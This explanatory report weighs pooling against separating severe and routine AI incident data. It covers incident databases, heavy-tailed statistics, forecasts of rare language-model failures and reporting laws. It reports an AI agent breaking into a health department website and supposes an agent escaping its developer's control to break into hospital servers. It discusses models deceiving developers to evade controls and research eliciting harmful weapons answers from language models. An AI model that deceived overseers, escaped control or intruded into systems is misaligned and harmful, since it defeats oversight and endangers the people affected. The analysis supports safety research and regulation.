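# Whether to Pool or Separate Rare, Severe AI Incidents and Routine Incident Data

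## What AI incident records contain and what pooling them means

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm to people, property or the environment. Several organisations keep public records of these events so that developers, regulators and researchers can learn from them, as aviation authorities have long done with crashes. The recorded events vary widely in severity. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, runs one of the records, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Over two days in November 2026, it included one entry on an AI assistant that mistakenly deleted a Chicago law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered, and one on Australia's decision to set up an AI regulator after an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a health department website.

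Analysts of such a record can study the rare, severe events together with the routine ones, study them separately, or build models that keep the two groups distinct but let one inform the other. Most of the argument over these options comes from workplace and industrial safety, the statistics of extreme events, and research on war. How far it applies to AI depends on what AI incident records contain.

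### The four main records

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which human editors compile from news articles and other public reports. Anyone may submit a report, and the editors file those that qualify under numbered incidents. Their guide defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record public claims without adjudicating every one. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, and Atherton (2026), in the database's own roundup, counted 148 additions since the start of May. The previous roundup (AI Incident Database, 2026) described scams with deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) as still prominent, alongside a "pronounced cluster" of incidents with AI agents.

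The amount of harm an entry represents can vary widely. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud and many children ended up in foster care. Editors could record the whole scandal as one incident or each family's case as a separate incident. The database also includes events that hurt nobody, such as Incident 8, which concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

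The AI Incident Database (AIID) leaves severity grading to optional classification schemes. One of the two most prominent, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covered 214 of the more than 750 incidents on file when Paeth and colleagues wrote. In one set of CSET grades, on the database's *CSETv0* page, 46 incidents are graded negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, with 16 unclear.

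The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects its entries automatically from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events among them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Another language model then writes a summary and fills in details, including severity, from the top three articles. The OECD does not verify the underlying facts. In mid-November 2026 the monitor showed about 19,011 incidents and hazards, nearly twelve times the AIID's highest number. Automation probably explains much of the gap, and the inclusion of hazards probably explains some of the rest. For example, the monitor has an entry for the unveiling of an Israeli cruise missile with AI targeting.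 The OECD also plans to take direct submissions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for these, seven of them mandatory.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It now covers ordinary algorithms and automation as well as AI, and controversies as well as incidents. Members of the public can submit cases through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and AIAAIC reviews each one, with particular interest in demonstrable harm and in secrecy that contributed to a backlash. According to an undated description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, the repository has more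 than 1,000 entries, which users can filter by location, industry, technology and impacts, among other things. The description mentions no severity filter.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a language-model pipeline that processes the reports on 1,600 AIID incidents and classifies each incident by risk, cause, harm and severity. Because the Tracker and the AIID cover the same events, agreement between them on how many incidents happened does not corroborate either count.

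### Two ways of grading severity

The definitions in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separate potential harm from actual harm and then divide each by seriousness.

| Term | Test |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to an AI incident; near misses belong here |
| Serious AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
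| AI incident | Leads, directly or indirectly, to injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | Leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
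| AI disaster | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope |

Among the categories for actual harm, every disaster is also a serious incident and every serious incident is also an incident, so a count of "AI incidents" under this definition already mixes all three. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction free to decide what counts as serious, and they allow that small incidents can add up to a serious one. Their terms also conflict with the AIID's, so a self-driving car that runs a red light and hits nobody is an incident in the AIID but a hazard for the OECD.

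The MIT Tracker scores incidents using the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The preset filters on the Tracker's charts treat levels 4 and 5 as "severe or catastrophic". Level 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an event can score 4 for financial loss and 1 for physical harm. Mylius, who developed the tool, does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that a given level means the same amount of harm in different categories. One of the Tracker's charts nevertheless sorts incidents by their highest score in any category, which makes sense only if the levels are roughly comparable across categories.

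The levels are also ranks, with no fixed distance between them. On a related scale, which the research group MIT FutureTech used in a survey of experts, level 5 applies only to more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. One step up such a scale can mean a tenfold or a thousandfold increase in harm, and averaging the levels hides the size of that increase.

### Storage, modelling and policy

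"Pooling" can mean a decision about storage, modelling or policy, and an analyst can accept one kind of pooling while rejecting the others.

Pooled storage means keeping events of every severity in one database. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* page gives the example of commercial aviation, which stores accidents (substantial damage or loss of life) and incidents (a substantially higher risk of an accident) in a shared archive under separate labels. AI law is moving partly toward separation. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require a handful of frontier developers to report only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, and do not require public disclosure. Some severe events may therefore end up in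 government files, while routine ones are recorded in public databases.

Pooled modelling means fitting one trend, or one distribution of severity, to every incident in the database. Unlike storing the incidents together, this commits the analyst to the claim that small and large events come from processes similar enough for the small ones to inform estimates about the large ones.

Pooled policy means using one figure, such as the yearly number of incidents, to direct attention and money. A regulator can do this without a statistical model, by relying on the total count.

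### One record, three analyses

A hypothetical example shows how much the modelling decision can matter. A regulator wants to know whether severe incidents are becoming more common. The record contains 400 routine and 4 severe incidents in one year, and 600 routine and 3 severe in the next.

A pooled analysis fits one trend to events of every severity. Total incidents rose 49%, from 404 to 603, and the model applies that rise to the severe incidents too. A separate analysis uses only the severe incidents, which fell 25%, from four to three. With so few events, a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 83% to more than a tripling.

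Partial pooling models the groups separately but links them, so that a group with little data borrows from the other. In a simple version the estimate is a weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of the severe group's own trend and the routine trend. The weight on the severe group's own trend is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s² is the noise in the severe counts, here about 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.58, and τ is how far the analyst expects the two trends to differ. Suppose the analyst thinks the trends usually lie within a factor of 1.5 of each other (τ = 0.4). The severe events then get about 22% of the weight, and the estimate is a rise of 29%. If a factor of 2.7 seems more realistic (τ = 1), they get 63% of the weight and the estimate is a fall of 3%.

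Seven events are too few to determine τ. The analyst has to choose its value using other evidence, such as data from other industries or knowledge of how the incidents come about, and much of the dispute over pooling is about what that value should be.

### Counts, rates and exposure

The invented record has only counts, and a count can rise while each use of AI becomes safer. A rate divides the count by exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as miles for a self-driving car or conversations for a chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm.

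Their case study covers people in the United States who turned to chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 2025. Matching entries in the AIID rose sixfold, from 2 to 12. The estimated number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure, meaning all conversations in which a user sought such help, tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from about 60% to 33%.

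The fall is less certain than those figures suggest. Mengesha and colleagues used the same user numbers to estimate both harm and exposure, so the change in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's published figures on how its own models responded, which they extended to every other chatbot. Their simulation assigns a 59% probability to use having grown while harm per use fell, and leaves 32% unclassified. An entry can also reveal little about the amount of harm. The 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries that summarised broad patterns.

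The OECD's monitor uses a different kind of rate, incidents as a share of all AI news. According to its front page, that share has fallen. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) likewise compares 14 themes by their share of coverage. But the amount of AI news is a poor measure of exposure, because a boom in stories about AI companies' profits would lower the share without any change in how safely people use AI.

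### Heavy tails and the power law

A rate still counts every event equally, but a measure that includes severity depends on how much the events differ in harm. A severity distribution has a heavy tail when a few events can make up much of the total harm. Human height doesn't have a heavy tail, since the tallest person in a stadium makes up a negligible share of the crowd's combined height. Fraud losses may well have one. On one day in November 2026, the OECD monitor listed a South Korean forger who had taken 377 million won (a few hundred thousand dollars) from two victims, and a North Korean deepfake scheme that had stolen more than $400 million in cryptocurrency. The scheme took more than a thousand times as much as the forger.

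The usual mathematical model of a heavy tail is the power law:

Pr(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^−a  for x ≥ m

Here X is the severity of an event, m is the smallest severity to which the law applies, and a is the tail exponent. Making x ten times larger multiplies the probability by 10^−a. With a = 1, a tenfold larger event is ten times rarer. Out of 1,000 frauds that cost at least $10,000 each, we would expect 100 to cost at least $100,000, 10 to cost at least $1 million and 1 to cost at least $10 million. With a = 2, a tenfold larger event is a hundred times rarer. When a is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the average loss in a growing record never settles, because sooner or later a new largest event raises it.

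Many papers report a + 1 instead of a because they describe the probability density, which measures how likely severities close to x are and falls as x to the power −(a + 1). An exponent of 2 in such a paper means a = 1. A reader who mistakes it for the tail exponent will think that events at least ten times as large are a hundred times rarer, when they are only ten times rarer.

Only data can show whether harm from AI follows a power law. The Tracker's five levels cannot show this because the power-law formula requires amounts, such as dollars or deaths.

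### What depends on the choice

People most often consult an incident database to find out whether risk is rising. Routine incidents usually far outnumber severe ones, so a pooled trend mostly reflects routine incidents, and severe incidents could double without visibly changing it.

The choice matters even more when estimating the chance of a catastrophe. An analyst forecasting an event larger than any on record has to extend a fitted curve beyond the data, where small differences in the curve grow. In the fraud example, raising *a* from 1 to 1.5 cuts the expected number of $10 million losses from 1 to 0.03. A pooled analysis estimates *a* from many small events, so the estimate is precise, but it is badly wrong if large events behave differently. A separate analysis avoids that error but has only a handful of events to use.

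What a regulator fixes first also depends on how it ranks incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that malicious actors form the largest risk domain among the AIID's incidents, and that the vast majority of entries in that domain concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A regulator that ranks problems by count would start with scams, while one that ranks them by the worst outcome they could plausibly lead to might start with the agent that got into the health department's website.

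## The case for analysing all incidents together

The argument for pooling makes four claims:

- Severe and minor incidents share causes, so minor incidents carry information about severe ones.
- Severe incidents are too few to support an estimate on their own.
- Analysts can check a model of the whole severity range on small, frequent events before they trust it on large ones.
- A cut-off between routine and severe incidents lets analysts set aside cases that don't suit them.

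The most important of the four claims is that severe and routine incidents share causes. If catastrophes and scams had unrelated causes, we could learn nothing about catastrophes from a thousand scams, however badly we needed the data. No work on AI appears to make all four claims. Support for them comes from aviation, drug safety, forecasting and the testing of language models, and much of it concerns something narrower than a single statistical model of all incidents.

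### One cause, different outcomes

The AIID took aviation as its model. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the database, uses the example of a small cockpit fire. Aviation authorities file it as an incident if the crew put it out quickly, or as an accident if it burns someone first. The cause is the same, and the label may depend on a few seconds. McGregor attributes aviation's safety partly to recording and studying both kinds of event, and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. He does not estimate how much of that fall came from the shared records.

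Airlines also learn from flights on which nothing went wrong. According to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025), analysts study flight-recorder data from every flight and can spot runway approaches getting faster or less well aligned before a landing accident happens. This works because engineers already know how a fast, misaligned approach leads to a crash.

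Kris Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed in 2023 that AI developers and deployers report near misses under a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme like aviation's. He objected that existing AI incident catalogues rely on the media, which report harms, whereas near misses can show how people prevented harm. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes filing an aviation near-miss report. He had entered restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out. No harm resulted, but the same confusion could recur with worse consequences.

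McGregor, Shrishak and Accascina all want people to learn from small failures, but none of them proposes fitting one severity distribution to every event. An engineer can learn from a cockpit fire without estimating how often such fires kill people. Their examples make a good case for storing all incidents together, but a weaker one for modelling them together.

*Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* summarises a more general mechanism from accident research. Normal accident theory holds that a minor error can cascade into a disaster in complex systems with tightly coupled parts. The accident triangle in workplace safety makes a stronger claim, that the ratio of minor to major injuries is fixed. Normal accident theory fits an AI agent with access to a company's servers better than a deepfake scam, since one fraud rarely sets off a larger failure.

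### Too few severe events to study alone

Suppose a database holds 1,200 incidents, none of them catastrophic. If each incident had a probability p of being a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^1200. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/1,200, or 0.25% per incident. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

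A bound of 0.25% is much weaker than it sounds. At the AIID's mid-2026 pace of about 590 new incidents a year, it would allow one or two catastrophes every year. Analysts would need 300 years of records without a catastrophe to lower the bound to one per century by this method.

The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent and alike. If the 1,200 incidents came in groups of ten, each caused by a single flaw, they might carry only as much information as 120 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 2.5%. Such repetition is common enough that the AIID has a term for it, "incident variant", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes as an event that shares causes, harms and system characteristics with an earlier incident. Incidents also differ in how likely they are to become catastrophes. A romance scam has almost no chance of becoming one, while an agent's break-in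 may have a real chance, so an average over both would not be accurate for either.

Drug safety researchers routinely use the rule of three, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm when the count is zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from reports that doctors and patients submit voluntarily. AI incident databases are much more like these voluntary reports than like clinical trials.

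Even a count of zero catastrophes depends on how the analyst defines "catastrophe" and "AI failure". Incident 3 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes that killed 346 people. An analyst can report no catastrophes only by setting the threshold above 346 deaths or by deciding that the crashes were not AI failures.

Severe incidents are scarce, and pooling them with routine ones provides more data. Suppose severity follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1. Estimating the exponent from 10 severe events gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6, so the chance that an event is at least 100 times as severe as the mildest one in the model could be from 0.06% to 17%. With 1,000 events of all severities, that range narrows to between 0.75% and 1.3%, provided that the same law governs mild and severe events.

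### Checks and cut-offs

Analysts can soon test a pooled model's predictions. Suppose they fit a power law to fraud losses between $10,000 and $1 million, and it implies that about ten losses should have exceeded $1 million. If the record contains 60, they know the model is wrong before anyone has used it to forecast a billion-dollar loss. An analyst with only ten severe events needs all of them to fit a model, so none are left for such a test. Even if the pooled model passes, the test supports it only within the range of the observed losses.

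Some forecasters arrange predictions about AI disasters by size. One created a set of markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. That forecaster's essay, *The curve of AI death*, argues that deaths from AI will probably follow some sort of power law, as deaths in plagues and wars do. It disputes the view that AI will kill a few people in car crashes and then, a few years later, everyone at once, on the grounds that the arguments for such a jump are too weak to overturn the pattern of other disasters. But applying that pattern to AI relies on an analogy, and people who expect a jump think AI will cause harm in ways that plagues and wars do not.

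Arranging forecasts by the size of the disaster exposes inconsistencies. On one set of Manifold markets, traders at one point gave a 55% chance to an AI disaster killing at least 1,000 people before 2029 and 56% to one killing at least 10,000. The larger disaster cannot be more likely, because any event that kills 10,000 people has also killed 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, so the percentages themselves deserve little weight.

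Severe incidents are few, so a small change in the cut-off for severity can change the trend. The regulator in the earlier example counted four severe incidents in one year and three in the next, a 25% fall. If a slightly lower cut-off adds one incident to the second year and none to the first, the fall disappears. If it adds two, the count rises by 25% instead. The pooled total for the second year is 603 in all three cases.

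Pooling removes the need to choose a severity cut-off, but someone still has to decide which events count as AI incidents. The creator of the Manifold markets had not settled whether a pandemic from an AI-designed bioweapon would count, and was inclined to count an event less the more easily it could be blamed on human error. The Boeing crashes raise the same problem because, as McGregor notes, people disagree about how far technology or human factors caused them. An analyst who blamed the pilots could leave 346 deaths out of the record without using a severity cut-off.

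### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Language-model testing provides the most technical example of reasoning from small events to large ones. A developer may try a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen many times afterwards. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that random sampling cannot measure probabilities that small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurred.

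They start by replacing a yes-or-no result with a probability. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this probability, p, the query's elicitation probability, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means that the query comes closer to producing a failure reliably. The next step uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide class of distributions, it implies that the highest scores thin out in a regular way. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

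log S(ψ) ≈ b − cψ

where b and c are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n deployment queries, they extend the line to the point where S equals 1/n, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 scores above −2 (p = 0.06%) and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5 (p = 1.1%). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score expected by 0.5. The line predicts that one query in 100,000 will score above −0.5 (p = 19%). A developer whose worst test query caused a failure about 1% of the time should expect someone to find a query that causes one about 19% of the time.

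In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and measured how likely four versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, were to give a particular harmful answer. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which uses every test score instead of only the top ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

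| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal model of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query's failure probability, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries that fail routinely, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure overall, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. When the team used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. In the worst-query experiment, 72% were. If that 72% covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% missed by more than three powers of ten on average.

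These results are weaker support for pooling than they first seem. They show that tests with no failures can contain usable information about rare failures, and that researchers can check forecasts of those failures on a larger sample. But the log-normal model, which pools all the data, did worse on every row. The better method used only the ten most dangerous queries, which were below the threshold of harm but nearest to it.

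The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. They also simulated deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a similar approach, but it split one set of 7,725 queries at random into test and deployment groups, so both groups came from the same distribution.

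The method has performed less well on prompts written by real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts of this kind, scoring how likely each model was to open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that this can happen even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. If one prompt in a hundred million is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, so the line will describe only the ordinary prompts, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred of the dangerous ones. In a separate experiment, where a model had to keep a password secret, they tested on the mildest type of attack and deployed against the others, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Time can cause a similar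 mismatch. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that the topics and wording of text shift systematically from one period to the next.

Incident databases are further from meeting these conditions. Jones and colleagues could measure how close each harmless query came to failure, but no one has such a measure for a deepfake scam. The researchers also drew their test queries at random, while journalists and editors choose which incidents enter a database.

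### Testing whether causes are shared

Pooling assumes that minor and severe incidents share causes. Critics can object that this is taken for granted, but defenders can reply that it is testable. Researchers can code the causes of both kinds of incident under one scheme and check whether the same causes appear in similar proportions.

Researchers have done something close to this in engineering. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* uses one scheme to code 966 findings about accidents and failed projects. The Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster and the troubled F-35 fighter programme both receive the code for inadequate testing. The people running a safety test on the rig did not properly investigate its questionable results, while the F-35's managers had asked for insufficient computer simulations. Whether these count as the same cause depends on how finely one codes. Categories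 as broad as "insufficient safeguards" make even very different incidents, such as a scam and an agent's break-in, appear to share a cause.

The choice of cases matters too. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* traces two university accidents to several common factors, including missing procedures and poor communication, and reports that nobody had investigated an earlier near miss in the same laboratory. Cases like this make pooling attractive, but a proper test of pooling would also need near misses from laboratories that never had an accident.

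Having few severe incidents also makes it harder to test whether they share causes with routine ones. Suppose half of routine incidents have a certain cause but only a fifth of severe ones do, and the record has seven severe incidents. A standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference only if none of the seven had that cause, which would happen about 21% of the time. The other 79% of the time, the analyst would find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the causes were shared.

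Evidence on the causes of AI incidents is also thin. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 AIID incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* and accepted the criticism that media reports rarely contain enough technical detail to explain what went wrong. The AIID has tried to fill this gap by collecting public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents since it started doing so had one.

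## The case for analysing severe incidents separately

Pooling assumes that severe and routine incidents share causes, but they may not. A romance scam works by persuading one person to send money. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's servers needs the right tools, a flaw in the hospital's defences and enough time to finish before anyone stops it. A regulator could halve the number of scams without making the break-in less likely. The best-known industrial example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, where managers had taken low injury rates as a sign that the plant was safe.

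One argument for separate analysis is this possible difference in mechanism. Another is that routine incidents are so numerous that they outweigh the severe ones in a pooled model. A third is that severe and routine incidents call for different decisions.

### How routine incidents swamp a pooled model

Suppose a record contains 990 frauds and ten break-ins by AI agents. Losses from the frauds start at $10,000 and follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. Losses from the break-ins start at $1 million and have a much heavier tail, with an exponent of 0.5. Each break-in has a 10% chance of costing more than $100 million, so a record like this will contain one such loss on average.

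Fitting one power law to all 1,000 losses gives a tail exponent of about 1.38, close to that of the frauds, because each loss counts equally and 99% of them are frauds. On the fitted curve, only one in 320 sets of 1,000 losses should include a loss above $100 million.

The checks that defenders of pooling recommend would catch this error, because the pooled curve predicts about two losses above $1 million and the record has about eleven. But the checks are less likely to catch it when severe events are rarer. If the record had only one break-in, the curve would predict one loss above $1 million and the record would have about two, a difference too small to stand out.

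Severe incidents can dominate some statistics, such as total losses. The 990 frauds would cost about $30 million altogether, and one bad break-in could cost more than three times that. A regulator who tracked total losses would notice the break-ins, but the total would vary so much with the year's largest event that it would be a poor guide to trends.

### Reduction and prevention

A regulator can deal with scams by trial and error, introducing a measure, watching the losses and adjusting. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that financial firms already compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. This approach accepts some losses while people learn, so it makes no sense for a pandemic started with an AI-designed pathogen, where the first incident may be catastrophic.

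Severe and routine incidents call for different decisions, which supports separate policies more clearly than separate models. A regulator could write different rules for scams and bioweapons while believing that one severity distribution describes both. An analyst has a reason to keep routine data out of an estimate of severe risk only if different mechanisms produce the two kinds of incident.

### Perrier's threshold model

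Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models such a mechanism mathematically. It works like a light switch, which does nothing when pressed slowly until it reaches a certain point and snaps over. In the model, a control parameter θ varies at random around a critical value θc. While θ is below θc, the system stays in a safe state and the damage, Y, is zero or small. Once θ passes θc, the system leaves the safe state for a new state, x, where the damage may be very large.

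If AI systems behaved like this, analysts could learn almost nothing about the damage above the threshold from damage records below it, since nearly all the entries would be zeros. Measurements of how close θ had come to θc would be far more useful, and Perrier suggests monitoring such parameters and keeping them away from their critical values.

The central result links the chance of large damage to the chance of crossing the threshold:

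Pr(Y > y) = Pr(θ ≥ θc + η(y))

Here η(y) is how far past the threshold the system must go to cause damage greater than y. Perrier describes this margin in two conflicting ways. In the theorem, η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows, so the right-hand side rises towards the total probability of a crossing. But a larger loss cannot be more likely than a smaller one, so this version works only if every crossing does unlimited damage.

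A later formula has the margin growing with y. It assumes that beyond the threshold the new state grows as (θ − θc)^m and the damage as x^p, which gives

η(y) ≈ C·y^(1/(mp))

where C is a constant. This version is consistent, because greater damage now requires a larger overshoot. But the threshold no longer produces the heavy tail by itself. In Perrier's working example m is 1/2. If damage grows with the square of x (p = 2), it is proportional to the overshoot, and it has a heavy tail only if the overshoot already has one. If damage is proportional to x (p = 1), an overshoot with a tail exponent of 2 produces damage with a tail exponent of 4. A tenfold larger loss is then 10,000 times rarer, which is a much thinner tail than the one the analyst started with.

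Perrier derives a way to translate the distribution of the overshoot into a distribution of damage, assuming that AI systems have such a threshold and that θ has a heavy tail. Perrier calls this a toy model, uses no AI data and leaves open what θ would measure. It could be the computing power used in training, how independently a system acts or the intensity of attacks on it. The model shows how severe incidents could arise from a different mechanism than routine ones, but it provides no evidence that they do.

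### Everyday and extreme cyber losses

Research on cyber losses does have data. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, took cyber losses from a database of firms' operational losses and separated "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks". They used the peaks-over-threshold method. The analyst chooses a threshold u, fits an ordinary distribution to the losses below it, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above it:

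Pr(X > x, given X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

β sets the scale of the losses and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the formula approaches a power law with a tail exponent of 1/ξ for very large losses. With u and β both at $1 million and ξ = 1, a loss that passes the threshold has a 1% chance of exceeding $100 million. With ξ = 0.5 the chance is 0.04%. Because only losses above u enter this part of the model, small losses cannot pull the estimate of ξ up or down.

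*Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (Eling and Wirfs, 2015), the slides for an earlier version of the work, gives preliminary results for 994 cyber losses found among 22,075 operational losses between 1971 and 2009. None of the five single distributions tested described the cyber losses adequately. The two-part model fitted best and gave the best estimates of value at risk, the loss that only a small, chosen share of events exceed. Its estimates of the average loss beyond that point, which matters most to anyone worried about catastrophe, were still "not ideal".

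The two-part model also fit the non-cyber losses best, so the split may be a general feature of firms' losses and doesn't necessarily mean that extreme cyber events have their own cause. Even the everyday losses are fairly large, because the database covers only losses above $100,000 (Eling and Jung, 2022, *Heterogeneity in cyber loss severity and its impact on cyber risk measurement*).

Eling and Jung used a later edition of the database with 2,852 cyber losses, 2,186 of them from the financial industry. A single distribution, the Tweedie model often used for insurance claims, fit the financial losses best. Part of the apparent gap between everyday and extreme losses could therefore come from mixing different industries. An AI incident database mixes far more than industries, so a two-part model might well fit it better than a single distribution, even if its severe incidents had no distinct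 mechanism.

### Separate reporting in law

Lawmakers have begun to separate severe AI incidents from the rest at the reporting stage. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) give a reason for having more than one reporting system. People report mistakes more freely when they don't expect a fine, but holding companies to account may require fines. Few systems in other industries pursue both open reporting and accountability.

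Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. The definition, in Article 3(49), includes serious harm to a person's health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues find that all four categories in the definition require harm to have occurred, though the rights category is a partial exception.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets reporting deadlines for "critical safety incidents". According to a floor analysis published by the California Legislature, developers of frontier models have 15 days to report one to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent.

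New York's version sets shorter deadlines. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The governor signed the current text in March 2026 and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

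The Act's definition of a critical safety incident depends heavily on harm that has already happened. Gomez and colleagues propose triggers that depend less on past harm, for use in a framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response.

| Event | New York's RAISE Act | Gomez and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Escalate immediately |
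| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Escalate immediately |
| A model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Reportable if a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm | Escalate immediately |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable without harm, if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No separate trigger |

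Under the Act, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California uses nearly the same categories, and Gomez and colleagues also identify deception as the only category that doesn't require confirmed harm.

Gomez and colleagues base their immediate triggers on the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report any case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, however few people are ill. They would extend this to AI where there is little time to intervene, where severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and where no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model without learning what the thief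 did with it.

The reporting trigger determines which incidents a separate record can contain. The laws separate incidents mainly by how much harm they caused, but the argument for separate modelling is about how incidents happen. For example, if an agent escaped its developer's control and broke into a hospital's servers without injuring anyone, New York's loss-of-control category would not cover it. The developer would have to report the event only if it fell under another category, such as deception, even though an analyst interested in a distinct mechanism would most want to see this kind of event.

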